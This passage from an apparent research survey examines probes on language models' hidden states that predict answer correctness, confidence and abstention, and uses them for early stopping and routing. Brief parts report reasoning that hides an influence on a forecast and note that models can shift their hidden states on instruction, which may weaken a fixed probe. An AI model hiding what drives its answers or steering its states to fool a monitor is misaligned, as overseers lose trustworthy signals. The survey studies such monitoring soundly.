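Hidden states still helped most where the output was least informative. On associated errors, the answer's probability was no better than chance, while the probe reached 0.69. This suggests the states contain some evidence of error beyond whether recall took place, though too little to rely on. Cheang and colleagues did not test P(True) or stated confidence, so asking the model about its answer might have revealed the same evidence.

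The group definitions may exaggerate the contrast. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the person's name more than the average correct answer did, so this group contains the errors that most resemble strong recall. The researchers acknowledge that their attention measurements partly follow from this definition. However, disrupting the hidden states directly, at the name or the last token, also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

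A probe that detects missing recall is useful for deciding when to look something up, because a search can supply the missing fact, but it is much less useful for catching confident mistakes about well-known subjects. Of Llama's answers about the most popular people in the data, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, compared with 1% and 94% for the least popular. Associated errors made up about 3 in 10 errors about famous people and about 1 in 100 errors about obscure ones. A service whose users mostly ask about famous people would get less from the probe than its average AUROC suggests.

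Refusal training had the same limit. After training on examples of unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. These experiments cover short completions about people, so errors in long answers may divide differently.

### Ranking questions and ranking attempts

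Privileged knowledge concerns differences between models. Two attempts by the same model can also end differently, and the usual AUROC says little about whether a probe can tell them apart. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the score into two parts. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the right-wrong pairs come from the same question, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

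where the first term covers pairs from the same question and the second covers pairs from different questions. A score that depends only on the question ties on every pair from the same question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the data contain one attempt per question, $\lambda$ is zero and the overall AUROC measures only the ranking of questions.

Even with many attempts per question, $\lambda$ is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the right-wrong pairs came from different questions. The gap between the top two logits had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The overall AUROC of 0.799 almost completely hides the weak result within questions, so output scores have the same problem as probes.

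Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning, and found an even larger difference. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems, so it could rank problems but was no better than chance at ranking attempts at the same problem. Bulut also tested a difficulty score that used nothing from the attempt itself. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the score had an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier papers reported for probes.

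In a separate test on two small models, Bulut measured whether signals from the first 512 tokens improved on a baseline of difficulty level, topic and simple features of the problem's text. The signals included entropy and the geometry of the hidden states. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but there were only 17 test problems. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the result is compatible with no gain or with a useful one.

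Kirin's study of the looped model Ouro-RLTT compares hidden states with length, token confidence and difficulty. An early test on 170 school maths problems used the text up to the final answer. Length features alone had an AUROC of 0.687, and confidence features alone had 0.569. Together they reached 0.731, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.797. However, if the correct number appeared before the final answer, the text was cut there, so the cut-off point depended on the label.

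For the logic puzzles, Kirin removed the effect of length by using only the first 48 tokens of every answer. On the first set of puzzles, hidden states gave a gain of 0.243 over the baseline. Adding two measures of difficulty, proof depth and prompt length, to the baseline cut that gain to 0.073, with an interval that included zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle holds difficulty constant. On the second, harder set, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 test pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). Token confidence and question features together did so in 52%. The first 48 tokens therefore contained information about the attempt, even though the probe had been no better than the question-based baseline at ranking answers to different puzzles.

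Much of this information was also in the text. A simple classifier that used word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the conclusion usually came sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly towards a wrong answer, and that the wording already shows signs of this.

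The within-question result did not clearly extend beyond this task and model. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on school maths, and 57% of 102 pairs on the logic puzzles with a related model. Both intervals included chance.

### Transfer to new kinds of question

A probe that detects something general about the model should work on questions unlike those in its training data, while one that has learned which topics in one dataset are hard should fail on them. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred mainly between tasks that needed similar skills.

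In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer of a probe that uses a model's hidden states from before it writes an answer. They computed the average hidden state at the end of trivia questions the model later answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong, then took the difference between the two as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. As a baseline, they trained a classifier to predict the same labels from a separate embedding model's vector for the question.

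The table gives AUROC for two of the six models. All the scores come from training on trivia.

| Test questions | Mistral 7B, hidden states | Mistral 7B, question embedding | Llama 3.3 70B, hidden states | Llama 3.3 70B, question embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
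| Olympic gold medals | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.835 | 0.449 |
| School maths word problems | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.499 | 0.573 |

The embedding classifier did better on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the hidden states did better on birth years and cities for all six. The embedding classifier had apparently learned patterns specific to the trivia data, while the direction in the hidden states captured something that other factual questions share. Finding that direction with 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as using the full set of more than 48,000.

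The direction failed on school maths word problems, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. Adding more trivia data did not help. The direction worked on simple arithmetic, so the failure concerns problems that need several steps of reasoning rather than numbers in general. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did even better on simple arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.913, so hidden states were not always the best signal even where the direction transferred.

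Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that is not in the question's meaning. Their comparison with an embedding model does not fully establish this, because another language model's hidden states might also represent how well known a person or city is, and probes trained on them might transfer to other datasets equally well. The probes on other models' hidden states in *Masked by Consensus* would have tested this if Ashuach and colleagues had trained them on one dataset and tested them on another.

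Some details fit the recall account. Replies of "I don't know" scored lowest on the direction. Among Mistral's wrong answers, one with an especially high score gave the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne as 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is famous, so the model probably had much to recall about him.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* tests a different kind of transfer, from artificial statements to realistic ones. It reproduces Azaria and Mitchell's results but points out that many of their false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe might classify such sentences correctly because they are strange rather than because they are false.

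The paper therefore builds false statements that are plausible to the tested model. It takes a true statement, substitutes other values, and samples from the versions to which the model assigns roughly equal or higher probability. It also drops facts that the model seems not to have learned. In the best layer of Llama 2-7B, probes trained on the original statements were 82.8% accurate on statements of the same kind and 74.5% accurate on the plausible ones. Training on plausible statements raised accuracy on them to 76.9%. Most of the signal therefore remained, although accuracy on statements about animals was only about 60%.

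The probes did much worse on answers that the models wrote themselves. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* samples ten answers to each trivia question and keeps only questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. Even though the probes were trained on the same kind of answers, their average accuracy was 56% to 59% for both models, depending on the layer, and tuning the threshold did not help.

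This test is harder than ordinary use because it keeps only questions with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which removes nearly all the information in question difficulty. Like Kirin's paired answers, it mainly measures whether a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The same probes might do better on a service's normal mix of easy and hard questions. The probes also used the last token, while Orgad and colleagues got better results at the exact answer tokens.

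Even successful transfer does not show that a probe detects correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement of its answers. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths and film questions several times, then judged whether their answers were correct. Lu compared wrong answers that the model confidently judged correct with right answers that it confidently judged wrong.

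Directions learned from correctness labels in one subject gave higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected in the other subject. A probe for correctness should do the opposite. This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject, and a direction learned from the model's judgements transferred above chance in every case. When Lu used the judgements to isolate the part of the signal associated with correctness, that part still scored the endorsed wrong answers higher.

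These conflicts come from a selected set of questions to which the model gave both right and wrong answers, so they do not show how often a probe would give a wrong signal in a deployed service. But they suggest that the part of a probe's signal that transfers best is the model's estimate of whether its answer is correct. A service can often get that estimate from the output, with a score such as P(True).

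## Whether models act on and report their internal confidence

If a developer can train a model to report the score that a probe of its hidden states would give, access to those states matters mainly during training. Afterwards, any service that receives the model's text can use the reported score.

Some operators also want to change a model's behavior, for example by editing its hidden states so that it abstains more often. A probe can suggest a direction for such an edit, but the edit may fail if the model's later computation does not use the information along that direction.

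### Testing whether a model uses decodable information

Even if a probe is accurate, the model may not use the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state during a run and observe the output. In the table, $d$ is a direction of length 1, $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit and $\mu$ is the average hidden state.

| Test | New hidden state | What a change in behaviour shows |
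|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction (steering) | $h + \alpha d$ | Movement along $d$ is enough to alter the behaviour |
| Removing a direction (ablation) | $h - ((h-\mu)\cdot d)\,d$ | The behaviour depended on the state's position along $d$ |
| Patching | The state from a run on another input | Something in the replaced state affects the behaviour |

For example, let $h = (3, 2)$, $\mu = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 0)$. Adding the direction at strength 2 gives $(5, 2)$, and removing it gives $(1, 2)$.

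A large enough edit can disrupt a model whatever its direction, so researchers compare the edit with a random vector of the same length. Srivastav (2026) made this comparison in *Steering the Language Axis* for a direction that separated Chinese from English sentences. Adding that direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, while a random vector of equal length gave 2.7%. Here, information that a linear method could decode also controlled behaviour, as it did in Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe-guided repairs at the end of training.

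Tests that find no effect are harder to interpret. Removing a direction at one layer and position may change nothing because the model has the same information elsewhere.

### Decodable beliefs about a hidden process

A hidden Markov model is a random process with a state that an observer cannot see. At each step, the state produces a visible symbol, then changes or stays the same according to fixed probabilities. Suppose one state usually produces A, another usually produces B, and the process rarely switches between them. After the sequence A, A, B, A, the first state is more likely. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the probabilities of the states, and researchers call these probabilities the belief.

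Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave such sequences to language models and trained linear probes to recover the correct belief from their hidden states. Then, for pairs of sequences that implied different beliefs, they patched the model's hidden state on the first sequence, at one layer and position, with information from the second. One patch replaced the whole state, another replaced only its main directions of variation, and the narrowest made the smallest change that would make the probe output the second belief. A patch succeeded if the model's top prediction became the one that the second belief implied.

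All three patches worked in Qwen3-1.7B, but not at every layer. When the hidden process changed slowly and its symbols were noisy, the probe was already accurate in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole state in those layers failed. Later layers can still get information from other positions in the sequence, which the patch did not change.

The effect of patching also depended on the type of sequence. A simpler statistic, the symbol that usually follows the latest one, was easy to decode from Qwen's states for both types. Patching this statistic had almost no effect on the slow, noisy sequences, but it worked nearly as well as patching the belief on sequences where the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state.

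The contrast was clearest in OLMo-2-1B, where a probe recovered the belief accurately but no patch moved the model's predictions towards those that the second belief implied. The patches may still have changed the output in other ways. OLMo also predicted these sequences poorly, which may explain part of the failure. At the last layer, a full patch reproduces the model's own output for the second sequence, so it can fail the test if the model's predictions do not already follow the belief. Whatever the cause, an engineer could use the probe to monitor the hidden process but not to correct OLMo's predictions.

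### Whether confidence affects abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on confidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it by temperature scaling. Then, in a separate prompt, they asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

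The second phase added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. The model's calibrated probability from the first phase predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty, the question's meaning or how easily a search found related text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

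Abstaining made GPT-4o's answers only slightly more accurate. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, about five points higher than when it had to answer every question. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, but the share it answered correctly also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%.

In the third phase, the researchers edited the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which the two options were close. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers used the difference between the groups' average hidden states as a steering vector and tested it on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards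 high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but less clear evidence that it represents confidence in an answer. The direction came from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode that choice. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the answers. However, the model chooses its most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same as the change in behaviour it is meant to explain.

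The fourth phase told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. The fitted rule put the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where $C$ is its calibrated confidence in percent. With a confidence of 80%, that threshold was only about 46%, although the instruction called for an answer at any threshold below 80%. Gemma rarely abstained with the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one with the most abstentions at the highest threshold. A service that puts a threshold in a prompt therefore needs to measure the threshold that the model actually applies.

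In all four models, and in both the second and fourth phases, calibrated probability and stated confidence each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. The two scores were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Abstention therefore depended on something that the probability of the chosen option did not capture, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

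Probes on Gemma's hidden state just before its answer gave a similar result. They explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. When a probe already used the hidden state, adding one score did little to improve its prediction of the other. The hidden state therefore contained more information about the model's confidence than either score alone, but it did not predict correctness any better. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated probability.

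### Confidence and readiness to commit

A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tested whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. Models first answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Each model then saw the question and its own answer again and chose either to commit, which would supposedly show the answer to a user, or to abstain. The study covered four models that answered directly and four that reasoned first.

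For each confidence score, Kumaran compared how well it predicted the two outcomes:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the average gap was 0.16 in favour of abstention for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for calibrated token probability.

A score that predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness does not, on that evidence alone, measure something other than correctness. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the first and third are right, and the model abstains below 0.5. The score predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is 0.75. This gap of 0.25 arises because the model applies a threshold to the score, which could still be an imperfect estimate of correctness.

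Kumaran used linear regression to remove the part of stated confidence that calibrated probability could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisier version of the evidence that calibrated probability reflects, the remainder should predict neither abstention nor correctness. Across eight pairings of a question set with a model that answered directly, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, where 0.5 is chance.

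The test depends on how well token probability represents the evidence for an answer. Token probability was a weaker reference for reasoning models, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where both scores were available. The prompts may also explain some of the result, because the confidence and commitment questions both included the model's earlier answer, while the token probability came from the original attempt.

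Stated confidence still contains some information about correctness. But a service that accepts answers with high stated confidence may largely reproduce the model's own preference for answering or abstaining, including its mistakes. Even if the score predicts abstention with a high AUROC, it still needs to be tested on answers known to be right or wrong.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state at the token just after its answer, before the model had seen the commitment question. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than a classifier that combined calibrated probability with two forms of stated confidence. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, about the same as that classifier, so hidden states added almost nothing to the confidence measures for predicting whether the answer was right.

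Most of the decision signal appeared after the model had an answer. At the end of the question, before the options, the decision probe's AUROC was 0.68 and the correctness probe's was 0.53. At the layer where the decision was easiest to decode, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01), so moving a hidden state along one direction would barely change the other probe's score.

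To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran built one steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low token probability. Kumaran then removed from the first vector the part it shared with the second. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining vector made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence made it abstain less, but the effect was smaller, possibly because the model already abstained rarely. The part specific to token probability also affected abstention. In Gemma 3, the two original vectors were too similar to separate, so this causal evidence comes only from Gemma 4.

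### Training a model to report a probe's score

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered hidden states, patched them and swapped them between runs to trace the path through the model that produces a written confidence score. Confidence information formed at tokens next to the answer, and the model retrieved it later when it wrote the score. A model can therefore have a useful signal near its answer but report a poor score because little of that signal reaches it.

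In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) found that linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence, however, averaged about 95% to 99%. Cacioli trained models to correct this mismatch.

The method trains a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct, then fine-tunes the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. Fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to some of them. After training, a service can obtain the confidence without access to hidden states, either by reading the stated number or by using the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens, which give a finer score.

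Averaged over six training runs, AUROC after training was 0.836 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.801 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.771 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right and wrong answers. At 70 billion parameters, two-stage training closed 66% of the gap between the model's confidence and the probe, and the token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.797. The paper's abstract gives no AUROC for stated confidence before training, so the high averages do not show whether training improved it. Scores that are overconfident can still rank answers well.

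The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. These results do not show that training on factual questions would help with maths or other skills, where probes have often transferred poorly.

Cacioli also patched hidden states at the position where the model states its confidence. These patches could move the confidence signal in either direction, while a control patch in the middle of the question had no more effect than chance. The results support the idea that training improved the path to the rating, but the experiment did not identify which parts of the model formed that path.

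A model trained this way can also inherit the probe's faults. If the probe learned to recognise types of question or the model's readiness to commit to an answer, the stated confidence will reflect those things too. Training the probe requires answers labelled right or wrong, so developers should compare this method with training the model directly on the same labels.

Agreement between a model's sampled answers can serve as a target for training it to state its confidence, without a probe. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its sampled answers agreed. The original plan failed because it kept only questions whose most common answer was right, which left too little variety in the confidence targets. The method worked after a revision restored 893 questions whose most common answer was wrong, for a total of 2,000. Because the revision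 was a response to the failure, the success needs confirmation on new data. The result also suggests that a model needs examples of its errors to learn when to state low confidence.

Training a model on decisions can also improve its confidence reports. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B learned to choose between answering a question and delegating it, and the benefit transferred to its stated confidence. This fits the evidence that reports and decisions depend on related internal signals.

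A probe of a model's hidden states can be better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, a probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability, which was overconfident above 0.5. The probe also did better on questions from two other sources. Recalibrating the stated probabilities might close the calibration gap without access to hidden states.

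When retraining is impractical, a system can use a probe to correct the model's stated confidence during a run. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) applies probes between the answer and the confidence field to detect confident answers that are probably wrong. It then lowers the stated confidence by editing only later layers, because an earlier edit would change the probe's input and could make its score unreliable. Models can partly alter their hidden states when a prompt tells them to, so a fixed probe that is accurate in ordinary tests may be less accurate under such instructions.

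## Stopping, routing and abstaining on a single question

An evaluation of a controller that acts on whether a score passes a threshold should measure how much computation the controller saves and how many right answers it loses.

Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens per question when it reasons and 50 when it answers at once. Over 100 questions, a controller that skips the reasoning on 60 saves 57,000 tokens, or 57%. If reasoning would have corrected three of those 60 answers and spoiled one, the controller loses a net two correct answers. Generating 64 extra tokens per question to compute the score the controller relies on would reduce the saving to about 51%. A probe on hidden states that the model computes anyway adds almost no computation.

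A controller also has to do better than skipping reasoning at random. If reasoning raises accuracy by 5 points overall, skipping it on a random 60% of questions loses about 3 points. The controller in the example loses 2, so using its score saves only one point of accuracy compared with random skipping.

### Thresholds from split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a probe estimates the probability $p$ that a reasoning model would answer correctly if it stopped now. A stopping point is "safe" if the answer would be right and "unsafe" otherwise. On a calibration set that played no part in training the probe, the method gives each point a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the true label. With $n$ calibration points and a permitted error rate $\delta$, the threshold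 is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. Here are nine invented calibration points.

| Rank | Probability of "safe" | True label | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Safe | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | Unsafe | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.93 | Safe | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.10 | Unsafe | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.85 | Safe | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.25 | Unsafe | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.60 | Safe | 0.40 |
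| 8 | 0.70 | Unsafe | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.10 | Safe | 0.90 |

When $\delta$ is 20%, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 0.70. The prediction set for each new point contains every label with a score of at most 0.70. At $p = 0.60$, "safe" scores 0.40 and "unsafe" scores 0.60, so the set contains both labels and the model continues. At $p = 0.84$, the scores are 0.16 and 0.84, so the set contains only "safe" and the model stops. Lowering $\delta$ to 10% raises the threshold to 0.90. When $\delta$ is 5%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the set always contains both labels and the model never stops early.

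The prediction set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, as they are when all are drawn at random from the same source. The model stops wrongly only when the set omits a true label of "unsafe", so on average this happens at no more than a fraction $\delta$ of all points.

The guarantee does not limit the share of stops that are wrong. If $\delta$ is 10% and the model stops at 20% of points, half of its stops could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one point at a time, so limiting errors over a run with many stopping points requires other methods.

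### LYNX

Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, use hidden states to decide when a reasoning model should stop. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Let the model reason through a set of training problems, and find every "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" in its text.
2. Cut the reasoning just before each of these cue words, prompt the model for a final answer, and label the cue by whether the answer is right.
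3. Join the hidden states at the cue word from two middle layers and the last layer, and train a small neural network on them to predict the label.
4. Set the stopping threshold on separate problems.
5. In use, compute the probe's score at each cue word. If it passes the threshold, prompt for the final answer, and otherwise let the model continue.

In one example, the model is asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 blue bolts and half as much white. At the first "Hmm", before the model had worked anything out, the probe's score was 0.84 and the prediction set contained both labels. At a "Wait" just after the model had reached the answer, 3, the score was close to 1 and the set contained only "safe". LYNX stopped there, after 258 tokens, while the full reasoning took 1,105.

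These examples use prediction sets with two labels, but the paper's formula instead sets the threshold using only scores from safe cues. The controller stops at a new cue if $1-p$ is no larger than the $1-\delta$ quantile of those scores. This limits how often the controller misses a safe stopping point, but doesn't limit how often it stops at an unsafe one. A higher confidence level would also make the model stop more often, whereas in the results it stops less often. Neither version supports the paper's claim that at least $1-\delta$ of early answers will be right.

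Akgül and colleagues also calibrated on one collection of maths problems and kept the same thresholds for other tasks, which they acknowledge may weaken the guarantee. In practice, the effect of the confidence level has to be measured. At a level of 0.80, accuracy on competition maths rose by 2.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell by 4.0 points for QwQ-32B.

The LYNX paper compared LYNX with DEER, an output-side controller that prompts the model for a trial answer at similar transition words and stops if the token probabilities are high enough. The table gives accuracy, with the average token count in brackets, for the LYNX setting whose token count was closest to DEER's.

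| Model and questions | Full reasoning | DEER | LYNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, school maths | 76.0% (1,751) | 69.1% (716) | 78.7% (792) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, competition maths | 68.0% (6,091) | 66.8% (2,446) | 70.2% (2,427) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, common sense | 40.5% (2,336) | 41.4% (1,086) | 41.2% (1,254) |
| QwQ-32B, school maths | 95.2% (1,406) | 94.3% (896) | 92.7% (942) |
| QwQ-32B, competition maths | 91.0% (3,945) | 90.6% (3,073) | 90.8% (3,061) |
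| QwQ-32B, common sense | 84.6% (1,021) | 84.9% (623) | 84.8% (667) |

LYNX did clearly better than DEER for the small model on maths. For the larger model, DEER did better on school maths, and the other differences were negligible. DEER's token counts cover the reasoning and the final answer, so they may leave out its trial answers. DEER also ran at only one setting, and tuning its threshold might improve its results.

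LYNX sometimes made answers more accurate as well as shorter. The DeepSeek model's largest gain on competition maths was from 68.0% to 76.2%. The abstract calls this a 12-point gain, but it is 8.2 points, or a relative increase of 12%. Some gains came from avoiding a token limit. On school maths, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 12,965 tokens, close to its limit of 13,000, and often ran out before giving an answer. LYNX cut the average to 1,046 tokens and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 85.5%. A rule that always asked for an answer after a fixed number of tokens might have achieved part of this gain without a probe.

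### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether a model's reasoning could be skipped. They had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation and then an answer on 27 classification datasets, which covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact checking. A linear probe predicted the model's eventual answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. When the probe was confident, the system returned that answer without generating any text.

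This reduced computation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average, though it fell by as much as 1.34 points on one dataset. For probes tested on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets left out of training, the reduction was 81% and the average accuracy loss was 2.3 points.

Ashok and May call these probes conformal, but they set the threshold by a simpler rule. They take the lowest cut-off at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on a validation set match the model's answers. Because this rate is measured on the validation set, it can be lower on new data. In one test, where the probe predicted whether the model would follow a required output format, it fell to 84%.

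Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. When they were confident, they were right more than 90% of the time. They were confident on 83% of a mix of harmful and harmless requests, and on 44% and 15% of two sets that included unanswerable questions.

However, probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. A probe can therefore predict which answer the model will choose without detecting whether that answer is right, so it can help a service save tokens but not decide when to abstain. Ashok and May suggest that linear probes cannot detect errors the model has no knowledge of. Several studies, though, have predicted wrong answers from hidden states with moderate success.

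Their main comparison is with full reasoning, so it does not show what the probe adds beyond the model's output. The model might give the same answer if prompted to answer immediately.

### Forecasts, evidence and forced answers

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested immediate answers and probes on models that forecast news events from retrieved articles. Its 8-billion-parameter forecaster was overconfident, and was right on 70% of the forecasts it stated at 93% and 44% of those it stated at 75%. The probe was better calibrated but ranked forecasts no better than the stated probability (AUROC 0.756, against 0.758). A service that tuned a threshold on labelled forecasts would therefore have little reason to prefer the probe.

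For two general-purpose GLM models, probes improved the ranking over stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783 compared with 0.669 and 0.691. Calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102. In some cases, the reasoning already contained an answer or a probability that the probe could detect. Without those cases, the probes' AUROC advantage was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111) for one model and 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) for the other.

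In a separate test on competition maths, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a baseline that averaged token probability scores over the whole response. After Ma and colleagues' confidence training, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865, so the training closed more than half of the gap.

The study then changed the evidence in the prompt to see whether the model's written reasoning reflected what influenced its forecast. Removing one article at a time gave 1,303 comparisons, and in 460 of them the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt. A second test inserted a misleading article into each of 489 prompts. In 81.2% of cases, the forecast followed the article and the reasoning cited it. In another 2.5%, the forecast followed the article but the reasoning didn't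 mention it.

Across both tests, the output of a correctness probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. The size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in stated probability, compared with 0.215 for changes in the reasoning.

The paper calls the probe a lie detector, but the test does not show that it reveals an influence that the full output hides. The output includes the stated probability, so anyone who runs the model with and without an article can see whether the forecast changes, and the probe needs the same two runs.

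The routing experiment used only the model's output. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter forecaster an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. On 67% of test questions, this forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. They took the eight most probable forced answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and computed the entropy. The table divides the test questions into thirds by this entropy.

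| Entropy of forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Right answer appears in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% | 16% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% | Not stated |
| High | 9% | 13% | 5% |

A small classifier decided when to skip reasoning, using the entropy, the top probability, the gap between the top two answers and the number of distinct answers. It cut generated tokens by 30% to 47%, depending on the test set. Accuracy changed by about one point or less, with no statistically significant loss. The study did not test a router that used a probe.

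The lack of a measurable loss is weak evidence for the classifier, because reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set, and skipping it on a random 40% of questions would lose only about 0.8 points. However, the classifier did beat both random routing and a router that used stated confidence. The paper's explanation is that stated confidence reflects how hard a question is, not whether reasoning would change the answer. The paper also proposes retrieving more evidence when entropy is high, but does not test this.

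### Judging retrieved evidence

Retrieval can make answers worse. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivia questions with and without an accompanying passage. Llama 3 8B was 70.8% accurate with no passage and 88.8% accurate with a correct one. Accuracy fell to 57.9% with an unrelated passage and 35.8% with one altered to support a wrong answer. If every failed search returned an unrelated passage, at least 42% of searches would have to find a correct one for retrieval to improve this model's accuracy.

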